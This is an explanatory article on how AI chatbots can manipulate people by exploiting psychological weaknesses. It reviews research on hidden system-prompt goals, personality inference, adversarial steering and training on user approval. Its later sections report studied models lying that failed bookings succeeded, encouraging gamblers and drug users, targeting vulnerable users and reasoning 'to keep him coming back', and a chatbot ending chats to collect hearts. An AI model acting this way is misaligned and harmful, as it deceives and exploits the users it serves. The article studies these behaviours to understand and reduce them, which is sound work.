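# Manipulation by AI systems through psychological weaknesses the user cannot see being used

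## What hidden manipulation by AI is, and what exactly is hidden

AI manipulation is influence by an AI system that changes what a person believes, feels or does by bypassing or impairing their reasoning. It usually works through a psychological weakness, meaning a bias, emotion, need or circumstance that lets an influence move someone against their considered judgement. The subject has become more important as people have begun asking chatbots for advice about money, health and their private lives. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, reports that conversations with AI systems measurably change people's beliefs in the laboratory. It found little systematic evidence that manipulation by AI is widespread or especially effective outside the laboratory.

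*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) illustrates the problem with a short conversation. A user tells a chatbot that they feel lonely and have nobody to turn to. The chatbot answers that it can be "the one place you come to", and adds that it knows the user is really introverted. The reply seems kind, but the user doesn't know that the chatbot's goal is to make them more dependent on it. With a benign goal, the same model might have offered support that left the user freer to look for company elsewhere. The conversation introduces an experiment in which the researchers gave a chatbot goals like the hidden one and measured people's beliefs before and after.

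### Manipulation and its neighbours

Manipulation is easier to understand when compared with four other forms of influence. Rational persuasion works through reasons and evidence that a person can examine and reject. If the chatbot had suggested a weekly walking group and explained why regular contact tends to produce friendships, the user could have considered the argument and rejected it. Coercion narrows a person's options until only one makes sense, as when a landlord threatens to evict a tenant who won't sign a new lease. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, point out that persuasion and coercion are both forthright, in that the target usually knows that someone is trying to influence them.

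Deception means causing someone to believe something false. Susser and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a partner to clean the house and lies that the partner's mother is coming to visit. The partner then reasons well from a false premise. Susser and colleagues count deception as a special case of manipulation, since a lie is one way to steer a decision covertly. But a person can also manipulate without lying, for example by playing on a friend's guilt.

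Nudging changes the setting in which people choose while leaving all the options open, as when a cafeteria manager puts fruit at eye level. Some nudges are plausibly manipulative, and Susser and colleagues distinguish them from the rest by asking whether the nudge is hidden and whether it exploits a bias or helps correct one. Putting fruit at eye level looks suspect on that test, unlike a nutrition label.

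Manipulation has no agreed definition. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Noggle, 2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts most accounts into three rough families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. It also notes that a minority of philosophers doubt manipulation can be defined. Philosophers also dispute whether manipulation has to be hidden, a question that bears on autonomy. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) proposes four axes along which definitions can differ: the system's incentives, its intent, how covert the influence is, and the harm it does.

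Manipulation is harder to distinguish from rational persuasion in practice than in theory. Bengio and colleagues call the distinction contentious because researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence. They expect that measures against manipulation will probably also curtail useful educational, emotional and commercial applications. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, think the theoretical distinction is important but "hard to sustain in practice". They give the example of a fitness coach who, in one session, cites solid evidence about the benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. It therefore seems better to apply the word "manipulation" to particular moves in a conversation than to whole conversations or products.

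### What sits behind the chat window

The chatbot in the example runs on a language model, a large network of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights, and a leading model has billions or trillions of them. Developers set the weights by training the model, and do not write its abilities in by hand. In the first stage of training, they have the model predict the next word across an enormous body of text and adjust the weights whenever it predicts badly.

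Later stages of training shape how the model behaves. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards outputs it wants, penalises outputs it doesn't, and adjusts the model's weights to make the rewarded kinds of output more likely. When the reward is based on people's preferences between replies, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developer chooses what to reward but doesn't choose which habits will earn the reward.

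The company that builds a product on a model, called the operator, is often not the company that trained the model. An operator shapes the product mainly through a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives along with the user's messages but the user does not see. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, the system prompt included the undisclosed goal and the line "You have a hidden incentive and you MUST NOT reveal it."

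An operator may have used a system prompt to ask for the reply that the lonely user receives, or training may have produced a model that writes this way without anyone asking. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) describe both possibilities in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. They note that training on people's preferences can reward agreeable replies and may increase dependence on the model's advice. They add that in either case the user may take the reply for personalised or helpful advice.

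### Five things that can be out of sight

"Hidden" can refer to several different things here, and the user, the operator and the developer do not all miss the same ones.

The user may not realise that there is an attempt to influence them. Someone who feels alone and reads a warm answer has little reason to look for an agenda in it. An operator who wrote the goal into the system prompt knows about the attempt. But if the tendency came out of training, the operator may not know about it, and the developer may know only that test users liked the model's replies. It is then debatable whether "attempt" is the right word, which is one reason to treat intent as a separate axis, as Carroll and colleagues do.

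**The goal.** People can know they are being influenced and still be wrong about the purpose. A customer expects a salesman to push a product, but may not know that he earns double commission on one brand. The lonely user might notice that the chatbot keeps inviting them back, but assume this is for their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which hiding the purpose is what matters, because a person who misreads the intention behind an influence may never consider whether to resist it.

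The goal is visible to the operator who wrote it but not to a developer who has never read that operator's system prompt. More worryingly, someone might tamper with a model during its development so that it pursues an objective unknown to both companies. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but that nobody has established whether such tampering is feasible in practice.

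The chatbot's offer to be the one place the user comes to is what El-Sayed and colleagues call a relational statement, a remark that encourages an emotional bond by implying a relationship between the system and the person. A user can feel drawn in by such a remark without being able to name the tactic. One participant interviewed by Smith and colleagues sensed that a chatbot was "trying to push me, but I didn't know how", and found that labels naming the type of pressure made it more apparent.

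The operator may not know the tactic either, because nobody needs to specify one. Smith and colleagues cite earlier work in which models told only to be persuasive used flattery, emotional appeals and false authority without being instructed to. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, found that a chatbot given only a hidden objective influenced people's decisions nearly as much as one also given a set of established psychological strategies. The tactic is still the easiest of the five to recover, because anyone with some training can find it by reading the transcript, but hardly anyone does. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that persuasion by these systems carries a new kind of risk partly because the vast number of conversations leaves them without human review.

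**What the system has inferred about the person.** In the experiment, participants filled in questionnaires about their personality, values and circumstances, and for some of them the researchers gave the model the answers and told it never to mention that it had them. The example reply, which mentions that the user is introverted, therefore reveals more than the real replies were supposed to. A commercial product doesn't need a questionnaire, since a model can infer a good deal about a person from what they have already typed.

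The user can't see what the system has stored or inferred about them. An operator can read a stored profile, but a guess the model forms mid-conversation may exist only as a pattern of activity in the network, with no list for the operator or developer to consult. Such inferences aren't sinister in themselves. El-Sayed and colleagues rank personalisation lowest in risk among the mechanisms they examine, because fitting sound reasons to a person's situation respects their judgement. For example, suggesting a small reading group to a shy person instead of a crowded party is good advice. The same knowledge becomes dangerous when a system uses it to choose which fear or need to exploit.

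**The computation inside the model** is often hidden from the developer as well as the user. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a specific output, because the model spreads information across its network, which makes it hard to isolate the part responsible. The available techniques for looking inside rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead. Shen and colleagues had their model name any tactic it had used in each reply and briefly explain why. This is useful for an operator, but the explanation is more text from the same network, and it doesn't establish which internal process produced the sentence about being the one place to come to.

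Part of the mechanism is in the machine and part is in the user's mind, and the user has no privileged view of either. Someone who returns to the chatbot the next evening may think they did so because it was kind, out of habit, or because they had nobody else to talk to, and may be mistaken.

Some of these five things can be revealed while others stay hidden. A notice that the operator profits when people stay longer would reveal the goal to the lonely user but make the tactic no easier to spot. A label reading "emotional pressure" would reveal the tactic but not the goal.

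### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Suppose the user does come to rely on the chatbot. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Outcome harm comes from what the person ends up believing or doing, such as letting their few remaining friendships lapse. Process harm lies in how the chatbot influenced them. If it bypassed or countered the user's reasoning, then on many accounts it harmed their autonomy, their capacity to govern their own life, whatever happened afterwards.

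Process harm and outcome harm can each occur without the other. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine an AI system that gives someone sound arguments for a healthier diet, after which the person develops an eating disorder. The outcome is terrible even though the process was respectful. In the opposite case, a chatbot guilt-trips a lonely user into phoning a sister, and the call goes well. The process was still harmful because the chatbot used guilt when it could have reasoned with the user. On this view, manipulation always carries some process harm, though a large enough benefit may sometimes outweigh it.

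El-Sayed and colleagues prefer to focus on the process, partly because outcomes depend heavily on the individual. Persuading people to count calories helps one person and endangers another who is already underweight. Effects on loneliness also vary. According to Bengio and colleagues, some studies associate heavy use of AI companions with greater loneliness and emotional dependence, others find that chatbots reduce loneliness, and others detect no measurable effect on dependence or social health. So even a complete record of a conversation wouldn't show whether a particular user will be worse off.

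Outcomes are worth looking at because researchers can measure them. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both process harm and outcome harm in nine studies with 10,101 participants. Their proxy for process harm was how often the model used manipulative cues. Their proxy for outcome harm was how much people changed their beliefs and behaviour compared with a group that only read information cards. The one model they tested did not consistently change people's beliefs and behaviour more where it used manipulative cues more often, so it is risky to infer either measure from the other.

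Akbulut and colleagues also called their second measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy", because people who changed their minds may have been responding to good arguments as well as to manipulative cues. Telling those two responses apart is the central difficulty of the subject.

Suppose the lonely user rates the statement that AI can provide emotional support at 40 out of 100 before the conversation and at 65 after it. The belief shift, the later rating minus the earlier one, is 25 points. It would be the same whether the user had weighed a fair argument, responded to flattery, or yielded to a system that had inferred how isolated they were. What can users, researchers and courts conclude when they can measure the shift but cannot see what caused it?

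## How a system finds and uses a person's weak points

Knowing which psychological weaknesses reliably influence people, and how a system could find the ones that matter in a particular person, helps narrow down what caused a change in belief.

### Three groups of weakness

Shen and colleagues divide the mechanisms that bypass reason into levers on emotion, on social norms, and on attention and processing. An emotional lever is a feeling that pushes someone towards an action regardless of its merits. A chatbot's reply can make a user feel guilty about cancelling a subscription, afraid that a headache is a tumour, or less lonely for as long as the conversation lasts. Some companion apps send guilt-inducing messages when a user tries to say goodbye.

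Social levers use the cues people take from one another. People tend to defer to authority, go along with the opinions around them (conformity) and feel obliged to return favours (reciprocity). Levers on attention and processing exploit the limits on how much anyone can think through. Urgency leaves no time to check a claim. Framing presents the same facts as a gain or a loss. A default takes effect if the person does nothing, as when a free trial renews automatically.

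Most of these tendencies are useful. Fear keeps people away from real dangers, and following a doctor's advice usually works better than devising one's own treatment. These tendencies become weaknesses when someone can trigger them without the circumstances that normally make them sensible.

Conformity is perhaps the social pressure with the best evidence. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch had people judge the length of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. People repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time, and Franzen and Mader found almost exactly the same rate in a 2023 replication. Bond's 2005 meta-analysis of 125 such experiments put the average effect at 0.89 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. But people conformed only 5% to 10% of the time when even one other person disagreed with the group. A chatbot can only tell someone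 that most people agree, which presumably has less effect than hearing a group of people give the same answer.

The evidence for reciprocity is weaker. In the "door-in-the-face" technique, someone makes a large request and, once refused, makes a smaller one, which looks like a concession that deserves one in return. When Genschow and colleagues repeated the classic experiment in 2021, 51% of people agreed to the smaller request, compared with 34% of those who heard only that request. However, a 2012 meta-analysis by Feeley and colleagues found that the technique makes people more likely to agree to a request but doesn't significantly change whether they carry it out. Burger and colleagues found in 1997 that the pull to return a favour had weakened considerably after a week.

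The evidence for repetition, which affects how people process a statement, has held up better. A 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues found that people rate statements they have seen before as truer than new ones, by 0.39 to 0.53 standard deviations. This can happen even when they know the correct answer, although one later study found no such effect for social and political opinions. As for urgency, Barton and colleagues pooled 416 results in 2022 and found that scarcity modestly raises people's intention to buy, though people don't always buy what they intend to.

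The tactics listed in marketing handbooks are a poor guide to what a chatbot could achieve. Some work, others barely do, and many of the experiments on them involved people interacting face to face.

### What a model can infer from text and behaviour

Users often tell a chatbot about their weak points directly, so the system only has to infer the ones they don't mention. For example, someone who types that they have nobody to talk to has disclosed a need that the system could exploit.

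Most research on this is about the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood). Researchers give people a questionnaire, have a model score the same people from something else they wrote or said, and correlate the two sets of scores. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) summarises earlier results, which showed correlations of 0.29 to 0.33 from Facebook posts and roughly 0.25 to 0.40 from other written text.

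A correlation of 0.3 is of little use for judging one person. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a model this accurate would place a user in the correct half of the population about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That could still be useful to a company with millions of users.

Richer material seems to help models judge personality. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) gave seven commercial models people's spontaneous streams of thought or daily video diaries. The models' scores matched people's ratings of themselves about as well as, or better than, established benchmarks, such as how well other people's ratings match those self-ratings. The average across models matched best. *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, a University of Michigan press article on the study, reports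 that the scores also predicted people's emotions, stress levels and mental health diagnoses. The article acknowledges that the study, which covered just over 160 people, did not test the models directly against friends or relatives, so its suggestion that AI may understand someone better than their close family does goes too far.

Interviews have produced much weaker results. Zhu (2025) tested four recent models on 555 semi-structured interviews. DeepSeek's estimates of conscientiousness correlated at only 0.15 with people's own ratings, and GPT-5-Mini's answers to several individual questions were almost unrelated to theirs. The questionnaire may explain part of the gap, because it had only two questions per trait and so measured personality too roughly for even a perfect judge to match closely. People may also reveal less in an interview than in a diary. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality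 Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (2025) likewise found limited agreement, and particular difficulty with extraversion, which had been one of the easiest traits to infer from Facebook posts. It therefore seems unwise to quote a single accuracy figure for how well AI infers personality.

Mood changes faster than personality, so a system would have to infer it from recent text, which can be short. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, six models scored diary entries averaging 120 words for negative feelings and other daily symptoms. A user may type that much to a chatbot in a few minutes.

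### Learning by trial what moves people

A system may know that a user is anxious without knowing which reply will influence them. It can also learn by trial which inputs lead to which behaviour, without using a description of the person. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) is the clearest early demonstration of this.

They began by recording people's choices in a simple game under ordinary conditions. They then trained a recurrent neural network, a type of network that carries a memory of earlier steps forward, to predict each player's next choice. Training adjusted the network's weights, Θ, to make this quantity as small as possible:

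L(Θ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log πₜⁿ(aₜⁿ)

Here aₜⁿ is the action person n took on trial t, and πₜⁿ(aₜⁿ) is the probability the network had given to that action. The sum is small when the network gave high probabilities to the actions people took. The result was a simulated player, which the researchers then froze.

Next, they used reinforcement learning to train a second network, the adversary, which controlled what the simulated player would see or receive on each trial. In symbols, training searched for the adversary's policy φ, its rule for choosing those inputs, that maximises

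J(φ) = E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T]

where T is the number of trials, Rₜ is the adversary's score on trial t for moving the player towards a target, and E is the average over many simulated games. The adversary worked within a budget or other fixed rules, since anyone can steer a player by paying for only one answer. Training on real people would have taken far too long, which is why the simulated player was necessary. Finally, the researchers ran the trained adversary on new people whom they had recruited online.

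In the first game, people repeatedly chose between two squares and earned a cent whenever their choice carried a reward. The adversary scored 1 when the person chose the target square and 0 otherwise. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, yet the 157 new players chose the target 70% of the time. It achieved this by assigning the target's rewards when the person was likely to choose the target, and the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose it.

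The tactic was also specific to people. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm got the simulated human to choose the target only 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the adversary trained on human data.

The second game required players to press a key for a common image and hold back for a rare one, over 350 trials. The 139 new players made 11.7 errors on average when the adversary arranged the order of the images, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. This effect is small, but the adversary could change only the order and received no information about how a given player was doing.

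In the third game, a person received 20 units in each of ten rounds and decided how much to invest with a partner. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary, playing the partner, decided how much to pay back. One adversary was trained to maximise its own profit, Rₜ = 3 × investment − repayment. It learned to repay generously at first, cut repayments sharply once people were investing, and return nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. The same method can also serve a benign goal. A second adversary, trained to equalise the two players' total earnings, left a smaller gap between them than random repayment did.

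The games were played for small sums and without conversation, and the adversary controlled most of what mattered. It is also debatable whether the first game exposes a flaw in people's reasoning. Someone who keeps choosing the square that has been paying out is behaving sensibly in a rigged game, which makes the influence look more like deception. But the adversary learned its tactics without anyone specifying a weakness to target. Dezfouli and colleagues ran simulations afterwards to identify the tactics their systems had learned, and left the relation between those tactics and familiar cognitive biases to future research.

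Other researchers have since found that images altered to fool an image-recognition network can also influence people's perception. In experiments that Google DeepMind (2024) describes, researchers showed people two slightly altered pictures of a vase and asked which looked more like a cat. People typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily, but the alterations influenced their choices. The effect was far smaller in people than in networks, according to *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*.

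A similar two-step method now exists for conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 56,283 political conversations to predict how far a person's belief would move. At each turn, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This made open-source models, whose weights anyone can download, 2.3 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale, but leading commercial models gained an average of only 0.6 points. Unlike the adversary in the games, the method picks the best next reply and doesn't plan the whole conversation.

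Predictions are also still rough. The models that Shen and colleagues tested predicted people's belief shifts with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, and some consistently overestimated or underestimated the size of the shifts. Training on user approval is a related way to find what influences people, using real users' reactions, and it can produce models that single out vulnerable people.

### Whether fitting the message to the person adds much

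A common fear is that a system will profile each user and write messages that suit their weaknesses. Matz and colleagues (2024) found some support for this. They had ChatGPT and GPT-3 write advertisements and political appeals for people with a given trait, such as an iPhone advertisement for someone outgoing. Of 33 tests of whether such messages worked better on the people they suited, 30 had results in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

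In the last experiment, with 297 people, a personalised advertisement for a weekend in Rome raised the amount people said they would spend by $117 compared with a generic one. Personalising an advertisement for a pair of trainers had no significant effect. Messages tailored to agreeableness didn't work in any experiment that included them.

Hackenburg and colleagues found a much smaller effect in a far larger set of experiments. They had 76,977 British adults rate their agreement with political statements before and after the study's conversations, in which 19 models argued about 707 issues. The simplest form of personalisation gave the model the person's initial rating and their written reasons for it. More elaborate versions also used nine further facts, including age, education and party, in the data for training the chatbot or choosing its replies. Personalisation added 0.43 points on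 average, and no version added more than 1 point.

Factual claims mattered more. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two psychological strategies, appealing to the person's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing, did worse than the plain instruction. Another strategy, the nearest counterpart to Asch's group, stressed that other people agree. It added at most 1.4 points, the gain from the second-best strategy. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in effect between the experimental conditions.

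Many of the models' factual claims were unreliable, so this doesn't show that they were mostly engaged in rational persuasion. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise.

 

The falsehoods don't seem to explain the persuasion, since telling a model to fabricate information didn't make it significantly more persuasive. But when instructed to use facts, this version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and hardly anyone could have checked that many in the nine minutes an average conversation lasted. A person who gives way because the chatbot always has another statistic may be weighing evidence or yielding to an impression of expertise, and the number of claims doesn't show which. The researchers also randomised the strategy, not the number of claims, so the instruction to use facts may have changed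 other things, such as how confident the replies sounded.

The two sets of results may conflict less than they appear to. Many of the tests by Matz and colleagues compared messages for one trait with messages for another, so a bad reaction to the wrong message would look like a benefit of the right one. Hackenburg and colleagues compared personalised conversations with unpersonalised ones. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, separated these comparisons in two experiments with 1,300 people, who each read six charity appeals and could donate from a ten-cent bonus. Some appeals were generic, others fitted the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and others fitted a contrasting profile. Badly fitted appeals did worse than generic ones in the first experiment, while well-fitted appeals did better than generic ones only in the second.

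The studies also measured different outcomes. Matz and colleagues mostly asked people to rate messages or say what they would pay, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes in people's political views. People can like an advertisement without it having much effect on them. In one of the experiments by Matz and colleagues, people rated the matching messages as more effective but weren't willing to pay significantly more. Subject matter may also matter, because people probably hold firmer views on immigration than on weekend breaks. But it can't be the whole explanation, because *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) reports gains from political advertisements matched to personality.

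*The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, a review of this research, adds that studies differ in the personal data they use and in how they deliver the message. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models political and demographic facts but no personality scores. Delivery may matter even more. An advertisement can't react to its reader, so it can be tailored to them only through a profile. Over a conversation of seven turns, even a chatbot without a profile can answer the person's objections. The 0.43 points therefore measure what a profile adds to a conversation that is already partly tailored to the person, and probably understate how much tailoring matters overall.

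A profile also leaves out how someone feels at a given moment. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people in virtual-reality headsets talk with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received data on the person's heart rate and pupil size and was told to infer their state and adapt its tone. Before participants knew about this, they rated the chatbot with the data 1.4 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. Over the whole study, attitudes moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without.

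The sample is tiny, and the chatbot without the data also lacked the instructions to adapt, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of the data and the instructions. In a pilot, judges saw replies adapt to emotion almost every time the model had both, but only 15% of the time when it had the instructions alone. Wei and colleagues did not test whether the model read emotions correctly. They found that 68% of its replies contained question marks when it had the data, compared with 92% when it didn't. The chatbot may have been more persuasive because it sounded more confident, even if it did not read participants' emotions accurately.

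## How training on user approval can produce manipulation nobody asked for

Dezfouli and colleagues built their adversary to steer people, and Hackenburg and colleagues built their chatbots to persuade them. But a developer who only wants to please users can also end up with a manipulative model.

Training on user approval means adjusting a model so that users rate its replies higher or use it longer. Developers have sensible reasons for doing this. Satisfied users are good for business, and users' ratings are free. Paying annotators to compare replies is expensive, and annotators may not want the same things as the people who use the product.

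A chatbot can win approval by giving better advice, but also by flattering the user, concealing a mistake, or encouraging a choice that feels good only briefly. A thumbs-up doesn't record why the user gave it, so training reinforces all of these behaviors.

Training on user approval can teach a model to manipulate people without anyone intending it. Suppose a model's replies to gamblers vary a little, and the more encouraging ones happen to get more thumbs-up. Training makes encouraging replies more common. The next batch then includes some that are even more encouraging, and these get even more thumbs-up. After enough rounds, the model may be urging people to bet, while the developer has seen only a rising approval rating.

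Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, put a version of this argument into mathematics. Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm what a user believes or implies even when it is false or unwise. Let x be a user's message, y a reply, and r(x, y) the reward for that reply. An idealised form of training turns the original model, π₀, into

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

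where β measures how hard the developer pushes for reward and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Now take a message that contains a false belief, and let p be the probability that the original model agrees with it. When β is small, training changes that probability by roughly

β · p(1 − p) · (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

Sycophancy therefore grows whenever agreement receives a higher average reward than correction. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero if the original model almost always corrects the user, so a model that is confident of the facts has some protection.

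People's preferences often favour the truth over agreement, but not reliably. Shapira and colleagues took quiz questions to which the user had suggested a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. They scored the replies with publicly available reward models, which are networks trained to predict what people prefer. The agreeing replies scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers selected replies more aggressively for high reward, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest.

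Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when people rate replies to their own messages, because these raters share the misconceptions in the messages. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can only learn what works on annotators in general. It has more information about a user, who wrote the message and may have a stored profile, so training can reward treating one person differently from another.

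### An experiment with simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when training exploits this possibility. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already received safety training, in repeated rounds.

In each round, the model talked to simulated users played by a second language model, which rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and discarded the rest. They then used a training method called KTO, which needs only single replies marked good or bad, to make the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely. The updated model held the next round of conversations, and the researchers repeated the process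 until ratings stopped rising.

There were four settings:

- **Therapy talk.** A user describes a temptation, such as gambling, drug use or violence, and approves of replies that support it.
- **Booking.** The chatbot tries to book something like a flight or a restaurant table, but the booking tool returns an error. The user can't see the error and dislikes hearing about it.
- **Advice on risky acts.** A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who go ahead have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly.
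- **Politics.** A user asks a question that reveals their opinions, and likes agreement.

The original model behaved almost entirely well, though it gave some bad advice on risky acts and often agreed with users' political views. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In therapy conversations, the model told a pharmacist with a gambling habit that taking medication from work to sell was "more like a temporary loan". When a booking failed, it told users that the booking had gone through, or carried on as if the error hadn't happened. It left out the drawbacks of risky acts when advising on them, and users took the risk far more often. It also learned to endorse even the most extreme political views.

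Not all of these results involve a psychological weakness. Anyone can fall for a false booking confirmation, because nobody can see the error. Encouraging a gambler to bet works only on someone who wants to hear it, and many people in therapy presumably prefer an honest answer.

Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy-talk experiment with two groups of users. The vulnerable users, whom the notes described as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement of their bad habits. The other users, described as independent, rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while behaving appropriately with the vast majority of users.

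The model also learned to target vulnerable users when their notes didn't call them gullible. In one variation, the notes said that the vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and it learned this faster than it had learned to target gullible users. This suggests that the model had learned a pattern in who approves of what, and that it could exploit a weakness without understanding it.

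In another variation, the two groups' opening messages were identical, so the model could tell users apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others. But half the users in these variations were vulnerable, which makes targeting much easier to learn than when only 2% are.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose 2% of users reward only harmful replies and 98% reward only honest ones. A reply scores 1 if the user rewards it and 0 if not.

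| How the chatbot replies | Score from the 98% | Score from the 2% | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly to everyone | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Harmfully to everyone | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Harmfully to the 2%, honestly to the rest | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

Targeting gets the highest reward, but only 0.02 more than honesty, and a developer might well stop training before the model learned from so small a difference. Still, nothing in the reward discourages targeting.

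Targeting also requires the model to recognise vulnerable users fairly reliably. With these scores, a harmful reply raises the model's expected score only if the user is more likely than not to be vulnerable. When 2% of users are vulnerable, a clue has to be more than 49 times as common among them as among other users to make that likely (0.98 ÷ 0.02 = 49). A note describing someone as gullible might meet this standard, but a personality estimate that correlates at 0.3 with a questionnaire almost never would. The 2% result therefore depends on how much the model knows about each user, and the experiment gave it a lot of information.

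Suppose a developer checks the targeting chatbot by reading 100 random conversations. The chance that none of them involves a vulnerable user is 0.98 to the power 100, or about 13%. To get that below 5%, the developer would have to read 149 conversations. This assumes that the reader recognises every harmful reply, which is optimistic. A test set that contains no vulnerable users will miss the problem, however large the set is.

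### Tests, filters and the model's own explanations

Standard tests missed the manipulation. Williams and colleagues gave their trained models two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. The sycophancy tests check, for instance, whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one, or praises a poem more when the user claims to have written it. The scores often barely moved, even for models trained on users who all rewarded harmful replies. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model. The tests include no users like those the model had learned to target.

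Adding safety training did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations. The researchers mixed standard safety examples into every round, and in some runs these made up as much as 75% of the training data. The test scores did improve, so a developer who relied on them would have been falsely reassured.

They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, filter out conversations it judged harmful before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting it produced a subtler problem. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and started talking people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter let many of these replies through, even though its instructions described hiding errors from the user as deceptive. Asking about the weather is ordinary, and it is manipulative here only because the chatbot is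 hiding a booking error.

Having the model explain its reasoning might help catch this. Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to reason in a private scratchpad before replying to a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was struggling to stay awake at work. When notes about him described him as open to other ways of coping, the model reasoned about the dangers of relapse and urged him to stay clean. When they described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, it recommended a small dose. In the scratchpad, the model justified this as a way to protect his job and his sense of worth, and added "I need to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back".

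Most of the explanations instead presented the harmful reply as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had written. The researchers compare this to motivated reasoning, in which people find arguments for what they already want to do. Training had never rewarded the scratchpad text, so the justifications seem to be a side effect of rewarding the replies. The researchers acknowledge that the justifications are weak evidence about what caused the replies. The instructions were also extreme, since they told the model to keep asking itself why until it reached the root of its motivation.

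No real people took part in the experiment, and some of the simulated behaviour was contrived, such as the booking tool that always failed and the risky acts that always turned out well. The models were also small. The researchers found similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, but the largest of those had 27 billion weights, far fewer than leading models have. A more capable model might resist this training better, or it might be better at working out who is vulnerable. The experiment shows that approval can teach a model to target people if some users reward harm and the model can identify them, but it doesn't show how often real users reward harm.

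### When the users are real

Meta has trained a model on the hearts that users of its Meta AI chatbot can put on replies, which they do about once in a thousand replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts and used it, along with rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They compared the resulting versions on live users, with at least a million messages for each. The version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. A version with less weight on hearts received 9.7% more, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%.

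The replies became more cheerful, and the share containing the word "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. In some conversations the chatbot said it at every turn. People often leave a heart when a conversation ends pleasantly, so training had made the chatbot try to end conversations that way, whether or not the user had finished.

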